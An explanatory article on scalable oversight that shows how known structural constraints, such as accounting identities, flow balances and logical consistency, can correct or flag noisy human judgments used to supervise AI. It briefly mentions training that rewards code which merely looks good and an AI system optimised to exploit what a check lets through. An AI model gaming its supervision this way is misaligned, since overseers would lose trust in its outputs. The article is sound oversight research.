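# Using known constraints to make noisy human judgments useful for supervising AI

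## Noisy judgments, known rules and the shortage of experts

In the supervision of artificial intelligence (AI), a structural constraint is a rule that every correct set of answers must satisfy and that the supervisor knows before collecting any judgments. For example, a company's profit equals its revenue minus its cost, and a knockout tournament has one champion. People often know such rules even when they cannot tell which answer to a question is right. Supervisors can combine the rules with cheap but frequently mistaken human judgments to find errors, and sometimes correct them, where nobody available could have settled the question directly. This matters because current AI systems give answers that very few people can grade.

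### Supervision and expert labels

Supervising an AI system means grading its outputs and using the grades. A developer may use them only to measure performance, such as the share of medical questions a model answers correctly, or may feed them back into training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of doing this, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training reinforces behaviour that human evaluators rate highly and penalises behaviour they rate poorly. The method works well as long as the evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. The paper's example of where it stops working is a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human evaluator could reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. If evaluators grade it anyway, training may reward code that merely looks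 good.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition of it as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively to align the training of AI models. The paper adds that no leading AI company has been documented using the field's protocols in production.

Expert labels are scarce and expensive. An expert label is an answer from someone able to settle the question, and supervisors treat it as correct. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of labelling by an expert oncologist at up to $500 an hour, for tasks that can take several hours each. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) notes that even specialists often find AI-generated solutions difficult to verify, and that accurately labelling the errors in a long chain of reasoning is slow and expensive. Some experts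 can tell only that an answer is wrong, not what the right one is.

Experts who can check a model's work have become scarce in physics. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The testers had at first marked several of these answers wrong, but after consulting the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. Once the physicists corrected the errors, the model's answers were right in every such case.

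Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. They asked physicists to review questions on which automatic graders had failed every attempt by a leading model. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the reviewers blamed the grader, the question or the reference solution in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in four. On a harder benchmark, CritPt, they reviewed only 56 of 70 challenges because they lacked the people and expertise for the rest, and they had to derive the reference solutions themselves. Lack of money is therefore only part of the problem, since hardly anyone can label some questions and the labels they give may be wrong.

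### Noisy judgments and their errors

Noisy judgments are human answers that carry information about the truth but are often wrong. How useful they can be together depends on what kinds of errors they contain.

Random error averages out over many judgments: a tired grader misreads a figure, sometimes upward and sometimes downward. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines it as the component of error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. Systematic error leans one way: a grader gives long answers more credit than they deserve, every time. In the JCGM definition it stays constant or varies predictably over repetitions, so anyone who knows its size can subtract it. Shared error is error that several judges make together. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives a well-known case: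 asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, the majority of a real crowd often answers yes. (The capital is Harrisburg.)

Graders can share a systematic error. If only one grader favours long answers, the others can outvote that grader, but voting won't correct the bias if they all have it.

### What a majority vote removes

The obvious remedy for unreliable judges is to ask more of them. Its mathematical basis is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that each judge picks the right one of two answers with probability p, that p is the same for all and above one half, and that the judges err independently. For an odd number n of judges, the majority is right with probability

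P(n) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. Take five judges with p = 0.75. Exactly three are right with probability 0.264, exactly four with probability 0.396 and all five with probability 0.237, which makes 0.896 for the majority. As n grows the probability approaches 1, and it does so quickly: Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the bound that the majority errs with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

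Now suppose that on one question in five, something misleads all the judges into giving the same wrong answer. On the remaining questions they err independently and are each right with probability 0.9375, so a single judge still scores 75% overall.

| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared error on one question in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 79.1% |
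| 5 | 89.6% | 79.8% |
| 11 | 96.6% | 80.0% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 80.0% |

Voting removes the random part of the error within the first few judges. Beyond that, even a vote of a million judges would still be wrong on every misleading question. Milder dependence between judges also greatly reduces the benefit of adding more. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, the average of n judgments is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) independent ones, so with ρ = 0.1, averaging a thousand judgments is about as precise as averaging ten independent ones.

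Keeping the judges apart does not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that judges who never communicate still see the same evidence and share a language, concepts and methods, which tends to make them right or wrong together. In its more realistic version of the theorem, adding judges still helps, but the majority's accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

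In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Majority votes, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time, but a majority vote of five equally accurate raters would have been right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent. Ties and uneven numbers of ratings may explain some of the shortfall, but the most likely main cause is sentences that mislead most readers.

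Replacing the people with AI judges does not remove the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models and found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

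Judges may agree because they are right or because something has misled them all. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking the quality of labels, updates the probability of each explanation as new judgments come in. To tell the two apart, a supervisor needs information, such as a known rule, that does not come from the same judges looking at the same evidence in the same way.

### Structural constraints

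Suppose a question has four options, exactly one of which is right, and a judge marks each option separately as true or false. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers, and only four of them contain exactly one "true". Those four form the feasible set, which is all the sets of answers that satisfy the constraints, whether or not they are correct. The constraint rules out twelve of the fifteen wrong sets without anyone considering the question, but it cannot identify which of the remaining four is correct.

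A hard constraint, such as "exactly one option is right", rules out any answer that breaks it. A soft constraint only makes such an answer less likely to be right. For example, a city's population rarely doubles within a year, so an estimate of such growth is probably wrong, but a supervisor who rejected every such estimate would occasionally reject a correct one.

Structural constraints concern the world or the way a question is posed. They differ from assumptions about the judges, such as Condorcet's premises that each judge is right more than half the time and errs independently. The table above shows what happens to a conclusion that depends on independence when the judges' errors are not independent, while the rule about the four options holds however badly the judges perform. Even without assuming anything about the judges' skill, a supervisor can use logic to rule out some possibilities.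 As Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) observes in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, two experts who give different answers on a test cannot both be entirely correct, but if they agree completely, any score remains possible.

Known rules also differ from patterns that a program learns from data. A program trained on old invoices may learn that delivery rarely costs more than a tenth of the price, which may be useful. But if the people who labelled the invoices made the same error, the program can learn that error too. A rule that follows from arithmetic, or from the wording of the question, does not depend on those labels.

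*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) is an early application of this reasoning to AI. Its premise is that people may be unable to judge whether a superhuman model's decision is correct, but can still find mistakes where its decisions break a logical rule they understand. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that a chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, forecast that sports records would sometimes get worse over the years, which records cannot do.

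### Three neighbouring methods

Asking more people adds judgments of the same kind as before, while a constraint adds information that is not a judgment at all.

Weak-to-strong training fits a strong model to a weak supervisor's labels and relies on the strong model's existing knowledge to avoid repeating the errors in them, whereas a constraint helps to find those errors. Burns and colleagues studied the method using small models in place of human supervisors. They measured the performance gap recovered, which is the strong model's gain over its weak supervisor divided by the gain that training on correct labels would have brought. When a model at the level of GPT-2 labelled language tasks for GPT-4, the strong model typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% with an added training term that favoured confident predictions. It recovered much less when the task was to predict which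 chatbot replies people would prefer, which is the task closest to real supervision by human feedback.

More recently, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* compared how well people and AI agents could improve such methods on two small open models. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, and the agents reached 97% after five more days. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the result in production.

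Rater assistance gives human raters an AI helper that looks up evidence or points out flaws. A constraint supplies a fixed rule, whereas the helper offers a second opinion that may be wrong. In the experiments of Jain and colleagues, raters working on the sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least confident improved from 69.3% to 73.3% when they saw the search results and quotations it had found. When they also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they accepted its mistakes and the gain disappeared. Once the raters had more practice, showing them the evidence no longer made a measurable difference.

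A supervisor can combine any of these methods with constraints.

### The central argument

The case for using constraints in supervision rests on four premises.

1. The truth satisfies the constraint.
2. Few falsehoods satisfy it.
3. The judges' errors mostly fall where the constraint rules them out.
4. The supervised system has not been optimised to exploit what the constraint lets through.

If all four hold, noisy judgments and a constraint can together do work that would otherwise need an expert.

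Suppose a judge marks each option in the four-option question correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The whole sheet is right with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41. A wrong sheet still obeys the rule that exactly one option is true only if the judge rejects the true option and accepts exactly one of the three false ones, which has probability 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.077. Out of 100 sheets, about 49 obey the rule, and 41 of those are entirely right. A supervisor who keeps only these 49 raises the share of correct sheets from 41% to 84% without consulting anyone who knows the answer, and can send the other 51 back for a second look.

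Aksu states the general law behind this calculation. Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by β/α, where β is the probability that a correct answer passes and α the probability that a wrong one does. Premise 1 makes β equal to 1. Premises 2 and 3 keep α small. Here α is 0.13, so the odds rise almost eightfold, from 0.69 to 5.3. This value of α describes the mistakes of a careless judge who is not trying to pass the check. Premise 4 lets a supervisor rely on a similarly low α for the AI system's mistakes.

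## Conservation laws and accounting identities: correcting numerical estimates

When the answers are numbers, a supervisor can use a constraint to correct them as well as to reject them. Suppose a judge skims a company's papers and estimates its revenue at 108, its cost at 57 and its profit at 39, in millions. Revenue minus cost must equal profit, but 108 − 57 − 39 leaves a residual of 12, so at least one figure is wrong. Reconciliation adjusts the three figures to the nearest values that satisfy the rule, changing the less reliable ones more. The same method works for any quantities that must add up, such as the water flowing into and out of a pipe junction, or a firm's regional and total sales.

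### The calculation

Write the judge's n estimates as a vector y and the constraints as a system of linear equations Ax = b, with one row of A for each constraint. In the company example there is a single row, A = (1, −1, −1), and b = 0. Let W be the covariance matrix of the judge's errors. Its diagonal holds the variance of each error, which is the square of its standard deviation, and its other entries are zero if the errors are independent. Reconciliation picks the x that minimises

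(x − y)ᵀ W⁻¹ (x − y), subject to Ax = b.

With independent errors, this expression is the sum of the squared changes, each divided by the variance of the estimate in question. Moving a reliable estimate therefore costs more than moving an unreliable one by the same amount. Provided that no constraint follows from the others, the solution is

x = y − WAᵀ (AWAᵀ)⁻¹ (Ay − b).

*Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series* (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2023) gives this formula for the common case where b is zero. The last bracket is the residual, and the factors in front of it divide it among the estimates. With a single rule that only adds and subtracts estimates, and with independent errors, each estimate's share of the residual is proportional to its error variance.

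If the three estimates are equally reliable, each changes by a third of the discrepancy of 12. Revenue falls to 104, while cost and profit rise to 61 and 43. The true figures are 100, 60 and 40, so reconciliation changes the judge's errors from 8, −3 and −1 to 4, 1 and 3, and reduces the sum of their squares from 74 to 26. The profit estimate gets worse, though, going from 1 too low to 3 too high.

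### Why the total error cannot grow

If the constraints are linear and the truth satisfies them, reconciliation never increases the total squared error. *Forecast reconciliation* (Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves this for forecasts, and the core of the argument is Pythagoras's theorem.

Treat the three estimates as the coordinates of a point y in space. The points that satisfy the rule form a plane, and the truth t is somewhere on it. With equal weights, the reconciled point x is the point of the plane nearest to y, so the line from y to x meets the plane at a right angle. The line from x to t lies within the plane. The points y, x and t therefore form a triangle with its right angle at x, and

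‖y − t‖² = ‖y − x‖² + ‖x − t‖².

The left side is the judge's total squared error, and the last term is the error that remains after reconciliation. They differ by the square of the distance moved, which cannot be negative, so reconciliation cannot increase the total squared error. In the example, 74 = 48 + 26, where 48 is 3 × 4² because each of the three estimates moved by 4. The same argument works for any number of estimates and constraints. With unequal weights and independent errors, it applies after the supervisor divides each estimate by its standard deviation, and the guarantee is then about total squared error in those rescaled units.

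The proof assumes nothing about the judge, who may be biased, careless or dishonest. Condorcet's theorem about majority votes requires much stronger assumptions. But the proof depends on the constraint being true. If the company had also paid 12 in tax and the rule had left tax out, the judge's three figures might have been correct, and reconciliation would have made them wrong.

### How much error the constraints remove

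The improvement depends on the number of constraints. Suppose the n errors are independent, each with mean zero and variance σ², so the expected total squared error before reconciliation is nσ². With m independent constraints, reconciliation removes all the error in m perpendicular directions and leaves it unchanged in the n − m directions within the feasible set. Each direction contributes σ² to the expected total, so reconciliation lowers the total to (n − m)σ², a fractional reduction of m/n.

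For the company, with one rule and three figures, the expected reduction in squared error is a third. The correction in the example removed 65% because the errors happened to be mostly perpendicular to the plane, with revenue too high and cost and profit too low. For twelve monthly figures and an annual total, m/n is only 1/13, or about 8%. A table of sales in four regions over four quarters, with all its totals, has 25 entries. Only 16 can vary freely, so there are nine independent constraints and the expected reduction is 36%.

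Asking more people is often just as effective. Averaging k independent judges divides the squared error by k, so one judge's reconciled figures are about as accurate as the average of n/(n − m) judges, which is 1.5 judges for the company. Unlike averaging, the constraint also reduces errors that the judges share. If every judge overstates revenue by 8, reconciliation with equal weights cuts the squared error from 64 to about 43, but it does so by spreading the mistake across the three figures. Revenue ends up 5.3 too high, and cost and profit, which were right, each end up 2.7 too high.

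### Knowing who is unreliable

Suppose the supervisor knows that the judge's errors have standard deviations of 4 for revenue, 2 for cost and 1 for profit. Dividing the residual in proportion to the variances (16, 4 and 1) assigns 16/21 of it to revenue, 4/21 to cost and 1/21 to profit. The reconciled figures are about 98.9, 59.3 and 39.6, and their total squared error is 2, compared with 26 under equal weights.

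The rule helps because it supplies a second estimate of revenue. Cost plus profit is 57 + 39 = 96, with a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, which makes it considerably more reliable than the direct estimate of 108. Reconciliation averages the two estimates, weighting each by its reliability.

The next table gives the expected squared error of each figure over many such companies, if the judge's errors are independent and average zero.

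| | Judge alone | Reconciled with equal weights | Reconciled with correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.0 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Cost | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Profit | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.95 |
| Total | 21.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

With equal weights, the total error falls, as the theorem guarantees, but the profit figure gets worse on average, not only in the unlucky case above. A supervisor who cares mainly about profit would do better to keep the original profit estimate. With correct weights, every figure improves on average, and the least reliable one improves most.

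Badly wrong weights can increase even the unweighted total squared error. If the supervisor assigns standard deviations of 1 to revenue, 2 to costs and 4 to profit, the corrected estimates are 107.4, 59.3 and 48.1, and the squared error rises from 74 to 122. The theorem still holds, because the error falls when measured with those mistaken weights.

### From national accounts to car sales

Economists developed the method to make national accounts balance. According to Deaton (2008), in *Stone, John Richard Nicholas (1913–1991)*, the economist Richard Stone constructed Britain's national accounts with James Meade during the Second World War. In such accounts, every payment by one party is a receipt for another, so total income and total expenditure should match, but estimates from different records rarely do. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo trace the least-squares approach to this problem to Stone,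 Champernowne and Meade (1942), who proposed in *The Precision of National Income Estimates* that each estimate be weighted by the inverse of its squared margin of error.

Four decades later, economists applied the approach to a much larger system. *A Balanced System of National Accounts for the United Kingdom* (1984) describes how they removed the discrepancies between the income, expenditure, production and financial estimates in 262 accounts for 1975. Their weights came from subjective estimates of each item's reliability.

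Chemical engineers took up reconciliation in the early 1960s, and Kuehn and Davidson published an early paper on it in 1961. When a plant is running steadily, the mass that enters each unit equals the mass that leaves it, but the flow meters never agree exactly. Engineers adjust the readings to satisfy these balance equations, which they also use to calculate flows that no meter measures. The German engineering society VDI accepts the technique as a replacement for expensive sensors in nuclear power stations.

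Errors in plant data don't always fit the assumptions made about them. Operators usually average the readings over time before reconciling them, which removes most of the random noise, so the adjustments mainly correct meters that constantly read too high or too low. One badly biased meter can distort the figures for its neighbours, so engineers run statistical tests for gross errors, which the next section explains. A leak or an unrecorded bypass pipe causes a different problem, because the true flows then violate the balance.

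The most active research today concerns forecasts. *Forecast Reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for sets of forecasts that must add up, for example across products or over time. A retailer's forecast of national sales usually differs from the sum of its regional forecasts. Forecasters used to predict only one level and derive the others from it, which discarded the information in the other levels. Newer methods forecast every series separately and then reconcile the forecasts, adjusting them so that they add up. In an empirical study of Australian tourism, Panagiotelis and colleagues found that correcting the forecasts for bias and then reconciling them worked better than doing either alone.

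Sometimes the answers must also be whole numbers. In *Automobile demand forecasting*, Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues (2025) worked with BMW on monthly forecasts for individual model variants, some of which sell in very small numbers. After rounding, the reconciled forecasts no longer added up, so the team used an optimisation method that considers only whole numbers that do, and that adjusts the noisier items more. The Pythagorean guarantee does not hold when answers must be whole numbers. If the true number is 0 and the estimate is 0.6, the nearest whole number is 1, which is further from the truth. The guarantee still holds when quantities simply cannot be negative, because the feasible set has no gaps or dents. The same is true of the limits on probabilities, discussed in the section on votes.

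### Ratios and other curved constraints

An unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force. If a judge estimates all three numbers, the feasible set is a curved surface instead of a plane. Reconciliation can still find the nearest point on the surface, but the line from that point to the true values may not be perpendicular to the line of adjustment, so the proof fails.

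A simpler curve shows how reconciliation can then make an estimate worse. Suppose a boat is known to be exactly 5 km from a lighthouse, so the feasible set is a circle, and a judge places it 3 km due east of the lighthouse. Reconciliation moves the estimate to the nearest point on the circle, 5 km due east. If the boat is really 3 km east and 4 km north, this increases the judge's error from 4 km to about 4.5 km.

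The points closer to the reconciled position than to the original one are those more than 4 km east of the lighthouse. The boundary crosses the circle 3 km north and south of the line between the two positions, and each crossing is √10 km, or about 3.2 km, from the reconciled position. Reconciliation has therefore reduced the error if the boat is within 3.2 km of the reconciled position.

*Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this condition. Reconciliation is certain to reduce the error if the truth is less than r from the reconciled estimate, where r is the distance from the reconciled estimate to the nearest feasible point that is equally far from the original and reconciled estimates. For a circle of radius R and an original estimate at a distance g inside it, r² = Rg. If the circle's radius were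 50 km instead of 5, the same 2 km adjustment would give an r of 10 km. The flatter the constraint and the larger the adjustment, the larger r is, and for a plane it has no limit. A supervisor can calculate r without knowing the truth, but has to judge from experience whether the truth is likely to be that close. The possible damage is also limited, since a 2 km adjustment can't increase the error by more than 2 km.

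The side of the curve on which the estimate falls also matters. If the judge places the boat outside the circle, the circle bends away from the estimate and reconciliation always helps. Nespoli, Biswas and Medici prove this for any surface that encloses a region without dents in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation* (2025). They also note that good forecasts tend to fall inside the surface, where reconciliation is not guaranteed to help.

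Their example is a parabola, on which one quantity is the square of another. Suppose a square plot of land is equally likely to have sides of 2 or 4 metres. The estimate of the side with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 3 metres. By the same measure, the best estimate of the area is the average of 4 and 16, which is 10 square metres. But a plot with sides of 3 metres has an area of 9 square metres. The two estimates violate the constraint even though the judge has made no mistake, and adjusting either one would raise its expected squared error. This cannot happen under a linear constraint, because if the quantities add up in every possible case, their averages add up too. A residual is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake under a curved constraint than under a linear one.

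One response is to estimate the chance that reconciliation will help. Nespoli and colleagues draw possible true values from a probability distribution on the surface and count how many are closer to the reconciled estimate than to the original one. In their experiments, reconciling only when this test favored it reduced the errors. Biswas, Zambon and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation*, reconcile whole probability distributions instead of single estimates. One of their methods moves each possible outcome to the nearest point that satisfies the rule. There may be more than one such point, since a boat placed exactly at the lighthouse is equally near to every point of the circle. Their other method keeps only the combinations of values that satisfy the rule and reweights them by their likelihood under the original forecasts. Both methods generally improved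 accuracy on datasets that included Swiss population and Australian tourism data, and the second was slightly more accurate and ran much faster.

### What happened with death and unemployment rates

Girolimetto and colleagues first tested reconciliation on simulated ratios. Even in the least favourable setting, it brought the estimates closer to the truth more than 79% of the time. They then applied it to two real datasets. One covered deaths, population and death rates among American men from 1969 to 2019, nationally and in nine regions. The other covered Australian employment, unemployment and unemployment rates from 1992 to 2024. In both, the regional counts had to add up to the national totals, and the rates had to match the counts. The table gives the average error after reconciliation relative to that of the original forecasts, so numbers below 1 are improvements.

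| Data and horizon | Equal weights | Weights from error variances | Weights from variances and correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, 1 year | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| Mortality, 5 years | 0.903 | 0.897 | 0.892 |
| Mortality, 10 years | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.962 |
| Unemployment, 1 month | 1.026 | 0.978 | 0.968 |
| Unemployment, 12 months | 1.063 | 0.980 | 1.014 |
| Unemployment, 24 months | 1.092 | 0.982 | 1.013 |

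The large gain in the first row comes almost entirely from the death rates, whose error fell by more than half, while the forecasts of deaths and population barely changed. Most of this gain did not require reconciliation, because dividing the forecast deaths by the forecast population reduced the error of the rates to 0.498 of its original size, compared with 0.477 for the best reconciled forecasts. The original forecasts of the rates were poor, and a forecaster could have discarded them. At ten years, reconciliation has a clearer advantage, with a ratio of 0.923 compared with 1.003 for division.

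In Girolimetto and colleagues' figures, reconciliation with equal weights made the unemployment forecasts worse at every horizon, although they write that all their methods beat the original forecasts. Weights based on the variances gave a steady improvement of about 2%. Also accounting for correlations helped at one month but did slight harm at the longer horizons, possibly because correlations are harder to estimate. The curvature of the ratios may not be why equal weights failed. The averages in the table count every series equally, whereas the guarantee for equal weights concerns the total error, which is dominated by the series with the largest numbers. The profit figure got worse for much the same reason, even though its rule was linear.

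### Applying the method to human judges

None of these results comes from reconciling human estimates. The plant data come from instruments, and the forecasts of tourism, deaths, unemployment and car sales come from statistical models. In the British accounts, people judged how reliable the figures were, but the study does not test whether their judgments made the accounts more accurate. Athanasopoulos and Hyndman note that reconciliation can combine managers' high-level forecasts, which may draw on information that is hard to put into a model, with statistical forecasts at lower levels. This is a possible use, but it does not establish how well reconciliation works on people's estimates.

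The projection theorem applies to human estimates as well as flow-meter readings, because it makes no assumption about where the numbers come from. Finding good weights is harder. Forecasters estimate them from past errors because they eventually learn the true values, but a supervisor without expert labels may never learn them. Asking several people the same question, or one person twice, shows how much the answers vary but not any bias they all share. The residuals help only a little. Over many companies, the average squared residual of the judge with standard deviations of 4, 2 and 1 would be about 16 + 4 + 1 = 21, but a judge who was equally unreliable on all three figures could produce the same average. A few expert labels, used to measure how reliable each kind of estimate is, could set the weights for all the remaining companies.

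Unlike a flow meter, a person can also use the rule to produce an estimate. Deaton remarks that double-entry accounts provide a check only because people fill in each account independently. A judge who has put revenue at 108 and cost at 57 may subtract and report a profit of 51. The residual is then zero, so reconciliation changes nothing, and the profit figure is 11 too high instead of 1 too low. To keep the constraint useful, a supervisor should ask different people for the three figures, or at least collect each estimate before the judge sees the others.

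## Which errors a constraint can reveal, locate and repair

Some errors leave no residual, like those of the judge who calculates profit by subtraction. Even when an error breaks a constraint, the supervisor may not be able to tell which judgment is wrong or what it should have been. In *DIA-datasnooping and identifiability*, Zaminpardaz and Teunissen (2018) separate three tasks: detecting an error, identifying the faulty measurement, and adapting the results to correct them. Their examples come from land surveying and satellite positioning, but the mathematics applies to any estimates that obey linear constraints.

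### Visible and invisible error

Suppose the true values t satisfy At = b, and the judge reports y = t + e, where e is the error. The residual is then

Ay − b = At − b + Ae = Ae.

The true values satisfy the constraint, so the residual depends only on the error. If Ae = 0, the constraint can't reveal the error. For example, a judge who overstates both revenue and cost by 10 but gets profit right reports 110, 70 and 40 instead of 100, 60 and 40, and the residual is 110 − 70 − 40 = 0.

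Most errors are partly visible. If the judge overstates revenue by 12 and gets the other two figures right, the error splits into two perpendicular parts:

(12, 0, 0) = (4, −4, −4) + (8, 4, 4).

The part (4, −4, −4) produces the whole residual of 12, because (8, 4, 4) satisfies the rule. Reconciliation with equal weights removes only (4, −4, −4) and leaves (8, 4, 4).

### Redundancy and observability

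According to Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation*, engineers call a quantity observable if the measurements and constraints together determine its value, and they call a measurement redundant if every observable quantity would remain observable without it. An error in a non-redundant measurement cannot be detected, because the other measurements and the constraints provide no check on it.

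Narasimhan and Bhatt (2015), in *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective*, illustrate this with a small plant. Stream 1 enters the plant and joins a recycled stream 2 to form stream 3, which passes through a unit and comes out as stream 4. Stream 4 splits into stream 5, which leaves the plant, and stream 6, which returns as stream 2. The four balances are

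F₁ + F₂ = F₃, F₃ = F₄, F₄ = F₅ + F₆, F₆ = F₂.

Suppose only streams 1, 2 and 5 have meters. The balances imply that F₁ = F₅, so the readings for streams 1 and 5 can be checked against each other, but any reading for stream 2 is consistent with the balances. In Narasimhan and Bhatt's simulation, reconciliation reduced the error for stream 1 by 13% and for stream 5 by 52%, but did not change the error for stream 2. With meters on all six streams, reconciliation reduced the error for stream 2 by 35%.

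Having as many equations as unknown flows may not be enough to determine them. Without the meter on stream 2, there are four equations and four unknown flows, but the recycled flow could still have any value. The equations together require F₁ to equal F₅, and that requirement gives no information about the unknown flows.

In 1981, Stanley and Mah found that looking for closed loops is a better test for such networks. If an extra 10 units circulated through streams 3, 4, 6 and 2, every junction would still balance. When no stream in a loop has a meter, the flow around it is unobservable, and when exactly one has a meter, the balances can't check its reading. Likewise, if three subsidiaries pay each other in a circle, overstating all three payments by the same amount leaves every company's accounts balanced.

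### Testing for gross errors

Noisy judgments almost never satisfy a constraint exactly, so a residual does not by itself indicate an unusual mistake. The supervisor has to ask whether it is larger than the judge's ordinary errors would explain. If those errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix W, and r is the residual, then

T = rᵀ (AWAᵀ)⁻¹ r

follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are independent constraints. With one constraint, T exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a supervisor can treat any larger value as a sign of a gross error, meaning one well outside the usual range.

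The test's accuracy depends on how well the supervisor knows the judge's reliability. In the company example, suppose each estimate has a standard deviation of 4. The residual then has a variance of 16 + 16 + 16 = 48. A residual of 12 gives T = 144/48 = 3.0, which is below the threshold, and ordinary errors would produce a residual at least that large about 8% of the time. If the standard deviations were instead 4, 2 and 1, the variance would be only 21 and T would be 6.9, so the same residual would be suspicious.

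The test also misses quite large mistakes. With standard deviations of 4, a judge would have to misstate one figure by about 19 for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Asking more people helps, even if they all make the same mistake. Averaging 16 judges whose other errors are independent reduces each standard deviation from 4 to 1, and the test then detects a shared mistake of about 5 80% of the time. A vote cannot remove an error that all the judges make, but averaging makes the part that violates the constraint easier to detect.

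To find the faulty figure, engineers divide each estimate's reconciliation adjustment by the standard deviation of that adjustment, and the estimate with the highest score is the main suspect. This method cannot identify the faulty figure when there is only one accounting identity and the errors are independent, because every estimate gets the same score. If the residual r has variance S and estimate i has error variance σᵢ², reconciliation changes the estimate by σᵢ²r/S. That adjustment has a standard deviation of σᵢ²/√S, so the score is always r/√S. In the example, all three scores are 1.73, and averaging more judges would raise them equally.

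A second constraint that shares a quantity with the first can show which estimate is wrong. For example, the judge might also estimate domestic and foreign sales, which must add up to revenue.

| Figure that is wrong | Revenue = cost + profit | Revenue = domestic + foreign sales |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Broken | Broken |
| Cost or profit | Broken | Holds |
| Domestic or foreign sales | Holds | Broken |

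Suppose the true figures for domestic and foreign sales are 70 and 30, and the judge reports revenue as 120 but gets everything else right. T is 12.5, above the threshold of 5.99 for two constraints. Revenue scores 3.5 and the other figures score 2.0 each. If the supervisor discards the revenue estimate, both sums give the correct figure of 100. Reconciling the figures without this test would leave revenue at 110 and raise each of the four correct figures by 5. *Modelling Power Network* (2017) describes similar damage in an electricity network, where a gross error at one node significantly distorted the estimates for three adjacent nodes.

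If the judge instead overstates cost by 20, cost and profit get the same score and the supervisor cannot tell which is wrong. Zaminpardaz and Teunissen prove that whenever two faults have the same effect on the residuals, allowing for both leaves some of the unknown values undetermined. The supervisor can collect new estimates of both cost and profit, or report only the values that the remaining estimates still determine. Here those include revenue, which the sales figures check, but not cost or profit. Choosing one of the two to correct would produce figures that balance but may be wrong.

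Identifying which figure is wrong is harder than detecting that an error exists, even when the constraints can distinguish between the possible sources, because random errors can make a correct figure look like the faulty one. Zaminpardaz and Teunissen studied a surveying network with the same structure as the table, in which two loops of height measurements share one measurement. An error in the shared measurement was always the easiest to detect, but when it was small, the test sometimes identified it less reliably than an equal error in another measurement.

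### Yes-or-no answers

For yes-or-no answers, a supervisor can replace numerical distance with the number of answers that would have to change to satisfy the constraints. Error-correcting codes, which protect stored and transmitted data, use the same measure. The minimum distance, d, is the smallest number of answers by which two different sets that satisfy the constraints can differ.

- Up to d − 1 errors are always detectable, because turning the true set into another legal set takes at least d changes.
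- Up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, are always correctable. If k answers are wrong, the true set is k changes away and every other legal set is at least d − k away. As long as k is less than d/2, the true set is the nearest.

In the question with four options and one right answer, any two legal sets differ in two places, so d = 2. The rule detects any single error but cannot correct it. If a judge marks two options as true, either could be the right one.

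Overlapping questions increase the distance. Suppose a judge says whether each of three photographs shows a dog or a wolf, and also whether each pair shows the same kind of animal. Only eight of the 64 possible sets of six answers are consistent. Changing the animal in one photograph changes three answers, and no two consistent sets differ in fewer than three, so d = 3 and the supervisor can correct any single error. If each answer is independently right with probability 0.8, three direct answers are all right 51% of the time. Adding the comparisons and correcting errors this way gets all three photographs right at least 66% of the time. Asking about each photograph three times and taking the majority would give 72%, but takes nine answers instead of six.

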